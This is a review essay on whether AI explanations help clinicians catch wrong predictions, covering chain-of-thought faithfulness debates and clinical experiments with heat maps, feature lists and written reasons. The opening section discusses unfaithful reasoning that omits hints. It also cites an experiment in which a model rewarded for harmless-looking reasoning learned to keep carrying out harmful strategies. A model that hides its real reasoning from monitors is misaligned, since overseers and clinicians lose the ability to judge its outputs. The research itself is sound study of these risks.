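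Barez and colleagues expect current models to fall short because a language model processes many things in parallel, while a written explanation is a single sequence. Asked for the square root of 144, a model might simultaneously remember that 12 × 12 is 144, run through a calculation and match the problem to similar ones. If someone deletes the line "144 = 12 × 12", the model may still answer 12 by another route. Barez and colleagues conclude that the deleted step was not causally relevant. But the model may have been using that step until someone removed it, so this redundancy is also a reason to distrust deletion tests.

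Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that critics mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. Any readable account of a large computation must leave things out, so omitting a hint does not make the rest of the account false. They gave several open models general-knowledge questions with hints, then re-examined the reasoning that had failed the hint test.

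One check replaced such reasoning with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in up to 60%, so at least some of the reasoning had affected the answer. Another check took reasoning that was influenced by a hint but didn't mention it, and attached it to the original question without the hint. If this raised the probability of the hinted answer, the reasoning itself must have carried some of the hint's influence. With hints attributed to a professor, the probability rose for all three small models on all three sets of questions.

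These results show that the reasoning affected the answer, but not that a reader could learn from it what mattered. In the referral letter example, the model's argument for the wrong diagnosis might well influence its final answer, yet the doctor would still not know that the letter had prompted the argument.

Their remaining evidence comes from repeated attempts. When Gemma-3-4b answered the same question 16 times, the chance that at least one explanation mentioned the professor was close to 90%, which Zaman and Srivastava take as a sign that single explanations are incomplete. However, this chance cannot fall as attempts are added. A model that mentioned the hint in just 13% of independent attempts would reach 89% after 16, but a doctor normally sees only one explanation. The other two small models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts barely raised the chance for any of the three when the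 hint was hidden in the question's formatting or metadata.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and they recommend using several tests together. Barez and colleagues accept that a faithful explanation can leave out most of the computation, that hint tests can overstate the problem, and that written reasoning can be useful for communication and monitoring. But they still consider an explanation unfaithful if it omits a critical cause. Their standard is more useful to a doctor deciding whether to override an answer, because a missing cause may be the best reason to reject it.

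Both papers also give reasons to be wary of training models to pass such tests. Zaman and Srivastava worry that developers will teach models to mention artificial hints without making them more likely to disclose real influences. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning learned to write it while still carrying out harmful strategies. Rewarding a medical model for reasons that doctors like could similarly make its explanations more convincing but no more faithful.

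## Experiments in which clinicians see heat maps or feature lists

Computational tests leave out the clinician, who may ignore or misread a faithful explanation. Testing whether explanations lead to better overrides requires an experiment with clinicians. The experimenters should randomly assign which clinicians see an explanation beside the prediction, include cases where the prediction is wrong, and score decisions separately for correct and incorrect predictions.

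If a study doesn't score cases where the model is right separately from cases where it is wrong, an explanation that only persuades clinicians to accept predictions can seem to help them judge those predictions. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients, and a feature list makes clinicians 10 percentage points more likely to accept any prediction, right or wrong. On a yes-or-no decision, they will get 8 more of the 80 patients right and 2 more of the other 20 wrong. Their overall accuracy rises by 6 points, although they are no better at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones.

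Such experiments need many wrong predictions. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct overrides from 50% to 60%, researchers need about 385 wrong predictions in each group. With a model that is 95% accurate, that means about 7,700 patients per group. Most researchers therefore use written patient cases, called vignettes, and choose how many come with a wrong prediction.

### Heat maps beside a biased model

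For the reference experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. The clinicians reviewed nine online vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were causing the respiratory failure.

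The first two vignettes had no AI, the next six included a model's predictions, and the last included advice from a fictional colleague. The team randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions without them. Three of the six sets of predictions came from a standard model, and the other three came from models that the team had deliberately biased on age, body mass index or image processing. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older.

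| What clinicians saw | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard predictions and heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased predictions and heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With biased predictions, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heat maps may therefore have helped, but they are unlikely to have made up the whole loss from the biased predictions, since even a 7.2-point improvement would have recovered less than two thirds of it. It is also unclear whether heat maps helped with the standard model, because the gains of 4.4 points with them and 2.9 points without them are close and the two intervals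 overlap heavily.

Most of the loss in accuracy without explanations was in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed conditions their patients did not have, according to The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors. If the estimates in the table are correct, predictions with heat maps would improve accuracy overall as long as fewer than about a third of them were biased in this way. Without heat maps, the limit would be about a fifth.

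The vignettes without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue could have affected every comparison with the baseline, though not the randomised comparison between clinicians with and without heat maps. The experiment also compared models rather than individual outputs, and a standard model is sometimes wrong too, so the results do not give exact rates of correct and harmful overrides.

### Why the heat maps did not prompt overrides

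The team had tried to make the fault obvious. They trained one biased model to predict age and presented its output as a pneumonia score, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The model's heat maps highlighted features well outside the lungs, such as bone density. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the predictions.

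To override for this reason, a clinician has to see that the colour on the map is in the wrong place, conclude that the model is at fault rather than the display, and reach the right diagnosis alone. Clinicians often get the diagnosis wrong on their own, with an unaided accuracy of 73%. The fault is also hard to recognise, because nothing on the image linked the coloured bones to the patient's age. Researchers cannot tell from diagnostic accuracy which of these steps went wrong.

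Wrong advice misleads clinicians even when the explanation is in plain words. Where the explanation was a heat map, clinicians may also have been unused to the format. None of the ten clinicians in an Oxford ultrasound experiment had used heat maps for image analysis before, according to *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025).

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, who chose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and 12 with a recommendation, and a third of the recommendations were wrong. Some recommendations had no explanation, and some had a placebo explanation, which said only that the advice was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. Others came with four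 features of the patient's history or with prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for people with insomnia. Five specialists had scored each drug for each patient from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The table gives the average score of the drugs clinicians chose, which was 0.357 without advice.

| Explanation | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
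| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians did worst when a wrong recommendation came with a feature list. They scored significantly lower than they did without advice, but the experiment did not show that they scored lower than the 0.298 for wrong recommendations with no explanation. Nicolson and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that explanations made treatment decisions worse, which is a stronger claim than the data support. A safer conclusion is that easily readable reasons did not protect clinicians from bad advice, so an unfamiliar format cannot be the only problem with explanations.

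The recommendations alone would have scored 0.667, but clinicians who saw them averaged 0.356, almost exactly what they scored unaided. Jacobs and colleagues wrote the recommendations themselves, so there was no model for the feature lists to represent faithfully, and the experiment tested how clinicians respond to plausible reasons.

Lack of training could also explain the *JAMA* result. Two thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be biased by patients' demographics, and fewer than a third had used decision support tools, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. But knowing more about AI may not be enough. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who called themselves "extremely familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were "not at all familiar". Clinicians with greater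 familiarity were also slightly less accurate and slightly more confident. They were apparently more willing to override recommendations but no better at choosing when to do so. Since clinicians rated their own familiarity and the experiment did not randomly assign training, lack of training remains a possible explanation for the *JAMA* result.

A later experiment suggests what a much clearer warning could achieve. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with respiratory failure. Each clinician saw three cases without AI and six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. For the other 134, the software hid predictions likely to do harm and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The researchers chose which predictions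 to hide using the patients' known diagnoses, which a real hospital system would not have, and about 89% of the hidden predictions were wrong.

For the diagnoses affected, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw the harmful predictions. Hiding the predictions recovered only part of that loss. It also made clinicians more likely to leave a condition untreated than without AI, especially those who had never used AI in their practice. Everyone in this group had ticked a box confirming that the model might or might not have predicted the condition, but some may still have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient didn't have it. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in respiratory failure, undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment.

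If an explicit instruction to decide alone does not restore clinicians' unaided performance, it is less surprising that a heat map highlighting the spine did not either. The result also suggests that a good explanation must do more than make clinicians distrust a bad output, because they still need some help deciding what to do instead.

### Explanations beside correct advice

Explanations seem more useful when the advice is right. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 223 physicians eight chest X-rays with a correct diagnosis for each. Half of each physician's images were meant to have arrows pointing to the abnormality. The analysis covered six cases because one patient was healthy and a technical fault removed the arrows from another's X-ray.

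The arrows improved the average performance of the 117 internal medicine and emergency physicians by 5.66%. The 106 radiologists improved by 3.41%, which was not statistically significant, perhaps because they were already performing well. Non-radiologists who received arrows and advice labelled as coming from AI were right 86.8% of the time, compared with 88.0% for radiologists who received advice without arrows, labelled as a colleague's. The non-radiologists' gain would matter in a hospital with no radiologist on duty at night.

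However, the advice in this experiment was correct, so physicians who agreed with it gave a correct diagnosis. The result would have been the same whether the arrows helped them see the abnormality or merely persuaded them to agree, and such persuasion would do harm when the advice was wrong. Gaube and colleagues expect that their participants would have followed wrong advice too, because physicians in an earlier study with the same X-rays often did. A senior radiologist drew the arrows, so the experiment shows the value of pointing to the right place, which a model's own heat map may not do.

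*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024) provides the best evidence that heat maps can help clinicians reject a mistaken finding. Radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, some with a model's predictions alone and others with heat maps as well. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.1% without heat maps and 83.8% with them, a difference of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3).

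Both groups had a detection rate of 90.4%. If that rate is the sensitivity, as its name suggests, the improvement came from the healthy cases, with specificity rising from about 68% to 77%. Radiologists with heat maps evidently raised fewer false alarms. We cannot tell from the averages whether the suspicions they dismissed were the model's or their own, so the gain cannot be counted entirely as correct overrides.

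These heat maps probably worked better than those in the *JAMA* experiment partly because of the task. A radiologist can look at a marked spot and decide whether it contains a lesion, the kind of check that Fok and Weld argue an explanation must allow, but cannot tell from a patient's bones whether the patient has pneumonia. Interviews with radiologists in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), a study of cancer-staging software, are consistent with this explanation. One type of explanation let them verify individual lesions and catch errors there, but not errors in how the software turned its findings into a stage. The type they trusted most resembled clinical reasoning and also took the most mental effort.

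Other experiments found little benefit beyond the prediction itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps, but the gain from adding heat maps was not significant. The study the review considered most rigorous compared three types of explanation and found that counterfactuals did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Its 118 participants were not experts, and those measures don't show whether anyone would override a wrong prediction.

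Feature lists did no better in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), which randomised 121 participants to see each feature's contribution, examples, or figures on the model's performance. Average sensitivity was between 0.60 and 0.62 in all three groups, compared with 0.10 when participants used a standard clinical prediction rule. The AI advice clearly helped them find infections, but explaining individual predictions had no measurable benefit over describing the model's overall performance.

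In some studies, gains attributed to explanations may have come from the predictions. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), 20 physicians forecast whether treatment would control lung cancer in ten patients each. When they repeated the task with the model's help, their sensitivity rose from 0.72 to 0.87 and their accuracy from 0.57 to 0.65. But they received the predictions and SHAP explanations together, and they had already seen the cases, so the study can't isolate the effect of the explanations.

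Counting favourable studies does not solve this problem. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 53 dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. They report that 38 of the 53 found better interpretability and diagnostic accuracy, and 22 found that some formats increased mental load or over-reliance, so at least seven found both. The counts also include studies of confidence scores, which give no reason for the prediction, and they give a small before-and-after study the same weight as a large randomised one.

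### Differences between clinicians

Average results can hide opposite effects on different people. In the Oxford experiment, nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician estimated fetal age by eye from 65 ultrasound images of the head. Sonographers normally measure the head instead, so nobody had trained for this task. They made estimates alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with an explanation as well, with at least a day between stages. The explanation combined heat maps with matching parts of images from the training data.

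The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate and to 14.3 with explanations, though the last change was not significant. When explanations were added, six clinicians improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6. One of the four wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Everyone completed the stages in the same order, so practice may have contributed, and some of the variation among ten people would arise by chance.

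In the Oxford study, clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to improve more. Nicolson and colleagues contrast this with *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), an intensive-care study that found no correlation between how useful doctors rated explanations and how much the explanations influenced their prescriptions. The two findings are compatible, because an explanation can strongly influence a doctor and still make the prescription worse. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict which clinicians would benefit in the Oxford study.

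Nicolson and colleagues also measured how far clinicians moved towards the model, using a standard formula:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − model's estimate).

A weight of advice of 0 means that the clinician ignored the model, and 1 means that the clinician adopted its estimate. Someone who first guesses 200 days, sees a model estimate of 180 and settles on 187 has a weight of advice of 0.65. The average was 0.65 before explanations and 0.71 afterwards, which was not a significant change.

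Weight of advice does not measure whether a clinician was right to change their estimate. The researchers therefore counted reliance as appropriate if the clinician moved towards the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, or did not move towards it when it was further from the truth. Appropriate reliance was 65.8% without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference.

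This definition avoids classing a numerical estimate as simply right or wrong, but it can count a good decision as over-reliance. Suppose the true age is 200 days, the clinician guesses 210 and the model estimates 188. If the clinician then settles on 200, the final estimate is exactly right, but it counts as over-reliance because the model's error of 12 days was larger than the clinician's 10. When two estimates err in opposite directions, choosing a value between them is often a sensible way to use a second opinion.

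Even with explanations, clinicians were about twice as likely to rely on the model too little as too much. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so they would have done better overall by adopting all its estimates. An explanation for this task would have helped most by making clinicians more willing to follow the model, whereas those in the *JAMA* experiment needed to be less willing to follow theirs.

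### Replacing the explanation with a false one

If the content of an explanation helps clinicians, replacing that content with nonsense should remove the benefit. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes.

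In the main experiment, eight clinicians chose doses for the same 40 cases in three rounds, at least a week apart. They worked alone in the first round, with the recommended dose in the second, and with the dose and a list of reasons in the third. Their choices differed from the dose chosen by three specialists by an average of 1.14 units in the first round, 1.01 in the second and 0.89 in the third. The difference between the last two rounds was not significant. Accuracy improved significantly among the four junior clinicians but not among the four senior ones, while both groups became more confident.

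For ten more cases, the researchers shuffled the reasons so that each feature appeared with another feature's contribution. Experts checked that none of the shuffled reasons could describe a rare but plausible patient, and nobody told the clinicians that the reasons were false. The system's benefit shrank and in some instances reversed, with junior clinicians most affected.

The team shuffled only the reasons, and the dose recommendations still came from the usual model. The clinicians were therefore evidently reading the reasons, and the drop in benefit probably came from overriding sound advice. But the benefit score combined accuracy and confidence, so some of the drop may reflect lower confidence, which is a sensible response to reasons that make no sense. The study also had only eight clinicians and ten cases, which provide at most 80 decisions, and the order of the rounds was fixed.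 The result is suggestive, and a larger randomised version would be worth running.

The test also does not show that the original reasons were faithful. To produce them, He and colleagues used an algorithm that minimised, in simplified form,

mismatch with the model + λ × conflict with medical rules.

As λ increases, the algorithm gives up more faithfulness for medical plausibility. In one case, a patient's insulin dose before lunch had been cut from 6 units to 3, and blood sugar after lunch had risen. The first version of the explanation showed this combination lowering the recommended dose. The researchers considered that wrong, and their rules changed the sign so that the combination appeared to raise the recommended dose.

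The rules changed the explanation but not the insulin model. If the model did respond to that combination by lowering the dose, the first explanation was faithful and gave the clinician a good reason to override. Removing it would hide that reason, just as removing the minus sign beside asthma would in the pneumonia model. Specialists judged 74.3% of the reasons fully correct after the rules were added, up from 52.5%, but they were judging whether the reasons agreed with medical knowledge, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

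### From vignettes to practice

Vignettes let researchers show clinicians the same case with and without an explanation, and introduce errors without harming patients. The conditions also favour explanations, because participants have one case on the screen and few interruptions. If a heat map does not lead clinicians to override predictions in a vignette, it is unlikely to do so on a busy ward. Success in a vignette is weaker evidence about use on a ward, because a doctor there may never open the explanation.

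Vignettes may make clinicians look too trusting or too sceptical, and it is difficult to tell which. As Gaube and colleagues acknowledge, participants know that their answers will not affect a real patient, so they may check advice less carefully than they would at work. But frequent errors may make them more wary, and half of the AI-assisted cases in the *JAMA* experiment used a biased model. Gaube and colleagues left out wrong advice partly because they feared that a few errors among eight cases would lead physicians to dismiss the adviser. In a hospital where a model is usually right, clinicians may stop checking for occasional mistakes.

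Short experiments also give clinicians little chance to learn how a model behaves. Jacobs and colleagues deliberately prevented such learning by labelling each recommendation as coming from a different model. This made the effect of a single error easier to measure, but it ruled out the long-term learning that Fok and Weld think faithful explanations may support.

Vignettes also limit what clinicians can find out. In Jabbour and colleagues' later experiment, the vignettes gave clinicians each patient's medical history, medications and examination findings, while the model used only the X-ray, laboratory results, vital signs and demographics. But the clinicians could not ask another question, repeat a measurement or see how the patient looked an hour later. The emergency doctors who correctly chose between patients with identical bleeding scores may have relied on what they could ask, measure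 or observe in this way. Vignettes are better suited to testing whether clinicians notice a bad cue than whether they override because of something learned at the bedside.

Physical simulations reproduce part of the clinical setting that online surveys leave out. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), doctors assessed six simulated sepsis patients in a mock intensive care unit, with a mannequin to examine and an experimenter playing the nurse. They prescribed fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) before and after seeing AI recommendations, some of which were deliberately unsafe. In a similar experiment, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), physicians changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the recommendation. This shows that advice can change decisions outside an online survey, but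 the figure does not separate the effect of the recommendation from that of any explanation.

The physicians' first prescriptions varied widely even for the same simulated patient, so scoring them against one correct dose would have been arbitrary. Labelling recommendations as safe or unsafe is more realistic, and doctors who piloted the eye-tracking cases agreed with those labels 93% of the time. These labels don't establish what would have happened to a patient. Strong and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of treatment decisions, and only four measured clinical outcomes in patients receiving real care or procedures.

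## Experiments in which clinicians read written reasons

Written reasons name a finding and connect it to the diagnosis, whereas a heat map highlights a region that the clinician must interpret. Three large experiments tested whether written reasons lead to better decisions, and their conclusions appear to conflict. In the first, written reasons on their own made doctors and medical students more likely to accept wrong advice. In the second, they misled lay people but apparently not primary care physicians, who gained less from the reasons than from a prediction alone. In the third, radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning did best, and the researchers concluded that the reasoning had helped them catch the model's errors.

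### Text with and without a heat map

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays in four sets of 20. The model suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and participants decided whether it was definitely present, maybe present or absent. They saw only the suggestion in one set, and also saw a heat map, a short written explanation, or both in the other three. The team chose the cases so that the suggestion was right 70% of the time.

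The same image classifier made all the suggestions, although participants believed they were using four different models. A text generator trained on sentences from real radiology reports wrote each explanation to fit the classifier's finding. Three radiologists rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct clinical information it contained, which does not measure faithfulness. In one case the classifier wrongly suggested bleeding into the lungs, but the radiologists rated the explanations highly, and participants who saw them tended to agree with the classifier.

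Across all cases, no format did significantly better than any other, but differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues separated right suggestions from wrong ones. On wrong suggestions, participants with text alone were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those with text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those with a heat map alone. The most misleading combination was a wrong suggestion with a relatively correct text, which made participants 10.1 points more likely to agree than with no explanation. When the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor, text did better than a heat map by 6.6 points. Text apparently made participants more willing to agree whether the suggestion was right or wrong.

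This readiness would look like an advantage with a more accurate model. If text alone and the combined format tied exactly overall, text alone must have gained about 3.1 points on the 70% of suggestions that were right to offset its loss of 7.3 points on the 30% that were wrong. If those effects stayed the same and the model were right 90% of the time, text alone would score about two points higher than the combined format, although readers would be no better at spotting errors.

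Combining text with a heat map worked best when the explanation was as good as the advice, meaning that a good explanation accompanied a correct suggestion or a poor explanation accompanied a wrong one. In those cases, participants who saw both were 6.3 points more accurate than those with no explanation and 7.1 points more accurate than those with text alone. This gain held after correcting for the number of comparisons, unlike some of the study's other results. Readers may have used the heat map to check the text, for example by noticing when the text described a shadow at the base of the left lung but the colour was over the right shoulder.

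A hospital cannot limit a model to cases where the explanation and the advice match in this way. When they did not match, the combined format lowered accuracy by about 4 points, a borderline result. But the team deliberately chose cases so that the explanation ratings were spread evenly. Without that selection, the model usually gave poorer explanations for its wrong suggestions, so the combined format might do better in practice than the overall tie implies.

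Participants' preferences were unreliable. On average, they ranked the text version first and the heat-map version last, and they judged the model with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, though both were equally accurate. They also took longer on cases with text (43 seconds) than on cases with no explanation (36 seconds), but spent no more time on incorrect explanations than on correct ones.

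### Physicians, medical students and lay people

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared people with different amounts of medical knowledge. The team is different from the Xu and colleagues who tested for decorative reasoning. *Nature Medicine* published the final paper in August 2026, but the figures here are from the December 2025 preprint. The researchers asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs. They gave 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin conditions.

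Each participant saw one of four displays: the prediction with the model's confidence, a heat map, similar images from the training data, or written reasons. GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, wrote the reasons. The researchers gave it a separate classifier's diagnosis and asked it to justify this from the photograph. GPT-4V therefore had no information about how the classifier had reached the diagnosis.

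The model was right about 10 of the 12 images shown to lay people. Without help, their accuracy averaged 69.7%. The table shows the change in percentage points with each display.

| Display | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

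Written reasons produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. Neither differed significantly from the corresponding figure for the prediction alone, but the gap between gain and loss was significantly wider with written reasons. On these averages, lay people would do better with written reasons than with the prediction alone if the model was right more than about 58% of the time. That calculation treats a missed melanoma as no worse than a false alarm, which few patients would accept. Nearly all of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles, and accuracy on melanomas hardly changed.

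Physicians started much lower, with a correct first-listed diagnosis 11.5% of the time without help. The model's help raised this by 21.5 points overall. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone, 21.6 with heat maps, 21.0 with similar images and 17.7 with written reasons. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), which covered the published paper, also reports the 25.8-point and 17.7-point gains.

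*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article by Zewe, reports that clinicians did best with only the prediction. Their average performance was best in that condition, but the 95% confidence interval for written reasons compared with the prediction alone runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better, so the two may well be equally useful to physicians.

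Wrong predictions barely changed physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the model's errors, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from the lead author's department, describes expertise as a firewall. Accuracy is too blunt a measure to support this, because physicians who are right about one time in nine have very little accuracy to lose. If a patient has pityriasis rosea and a physician switches from eczema to Lyme disease because the model wrongly predicts it, both answers are wrong and measured accuracy stays the same. Lay people had only two options and were usually right to begin with, so following a wrong prediction normally meant giving up a correct answer.

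The medical students are a better comparison because they did the same task. Xu and colleagues classed participants as "deferential" if they got every case wrong that the model got wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 points lower among physicians than among students. It was 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less.

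This label, however, partly measures skill. Each physician saw two or three cases with a wrong prediction. A physician who ignored the model and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each case would still get them all wrong, and so be labeled deferential, 78% of the time with two cases and 69% with three. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants had lower unaided accuracy, since weaker diagnosticians are more likely to get the label whether or not they defer. Because participants typed their diagnoses, the researchers could measure harmful influence much more directly by counting how often people switched to the particular wrong diagnosis the model had suggested.

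Written reasons had one apparent benefit for physicians, whose confidence tracked their accuracy better. The correlation was 0.49, compared with 0.08 when they worked without the model, and the benefit held even when the prediction was wrong. A physician who can tell that a diagnosis is uncertain has a reason to refer the patient or order a biopsy, so this could matter more in a clinic than a small difference in accuracy.

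### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short history and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis. One group worked without support. The other three each received GPT-4's advice in a different form: its ordinary answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

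The ordinary answers sometimes included reasons too. The one in the paper's example linked the scan findings to metastatic cancer in three sentences. Ordinary answers averaged 63 words and step-by-step answers averaged 189, so the experiment partly compared short reasons with long ones.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without support (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The ordinary answer raised accuracy by 5.0 points and the ranked list by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Accuracy was also 7.2 points higher with step-by-step reasoning than with the ordinary answer (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning "helps physicians to identify and correct potential errors" in the model's predictions.

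Their own figures on adherence can be used to test this claim. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model, depending on whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. For the ranked list, it counts agreement with the first diagnosis.

| Format | Diagnosis right, explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong |
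|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who read the ordinary answer, which is evidence against the claim that such reasoning exposes errors. They did follow wrong diagnoses less often than radiologists who read a ranked list, who usually accepted the first diagnosis even when it was wrong. In three of the seven cases where the list's first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from considering anything else. Their results are better evidence that a ranked list hinders doctors from overriding errors than that step-by-step reasoning helps them do so.

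The correctness of the explanation had no consistent effect on agreement, although radiologists who were checking the reasoning should also have hesitated when it contained mistakes. With step-by-step answers and a right diagnosis, they agreed slightly more often when the explanation was wrong. With the other two formats, agreement was lower with a wrong explanation when the diagnosis was right, by 9 points for the ordinary answer and 13 for the list, but higher when the diagnosis was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues describe the influence of the explanation's correctness as limited.

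These rates are based on few cases. GPT-4 was wrong about four of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, five when it answered normally and seven when it ranked diagnoses. The wrong diagnoses may also have differed between the three formats, so those in the ranked lists may have been more tempting.

The model's accuracy explains part of the 7.2-point advantage. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when asked to reason step by step and in 75% when asked for an ordinary answer, a difference of one case in 20. Radiologists followed correct advice about 90% of the time, so that extra case could account for as much as 4.5 points. The true figure is probably lower, because some radiologists would have diagnosed that case correctly without the advice.

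Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of correctness. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage when they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. But it had no significant advantage when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the ordinary answer. The researchers object that this restriction removes the cases where support made the most difference. Their objection is reasonable, and with accuracy that high, the remaining cases can't have included many in which wrong advice misled people.

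The table suggests that if step-by-step reasoning had an effect of its own, it was to help radiologists stick with correct diagnoses, even when the reasoning was flawed. By the earlier arithmetic on overriding, this helps when a model is usually right but does not protect against wrong diagnoses. A better test would keep the diagnoses the same and change only the text, as Kayser and colleagues and Xu and colleagues did.

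### Advice before or after a first judgement

Xu and colleagues also randomised when participants saw the model's advice. Half made their own diagnosis, saw the advice and then gave a final answer. The rest saw the advice first, answered, and then answered again with the advice hidden. Final accuracy was almost the same in both groups. Physicians who judged first ended up 2.0 points less accurate than those who saw the advice first (confidence interval 9.1 points less to 5.0 points more), and lay people who judged first ended up 0.5 points more accurate.

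The researchers nevertheless recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the model's, mainly because of how the order affected deference. Among physicians shown written reasons, the share classed as deferential was 19 points higher when the advice came first. Columbia DBMI calls this a weak point in the firewall. The order was randomly assigned, so skill should be similar in both groups, which makes this comparison fairer than the one between physicians and students. But each of the eight combinations of display and order had only about 19 physicians, so a 19-point difference is about four people. After adjustment, the difference shrank to 12 points and was not significant.

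Spitzer and colleagues, by contrast, lean towards showing doctors suggestions before they form a hypothesis. They cite earlier research on diagnostic support in which suggestions improved accuracy significantly at that stage but made little difference afterwards. They did not test the order themselves.

The two positions may describe the same effect. Early advice probably has more influence, which helps when the model is better than the clinician's first guess and harms when it is worse. A clinician who has already settled on a diagnosis may be more willing to override the model in either case. If so, the best order depends on how accurate the model is and on whether a missed error does more harm than a needless override.

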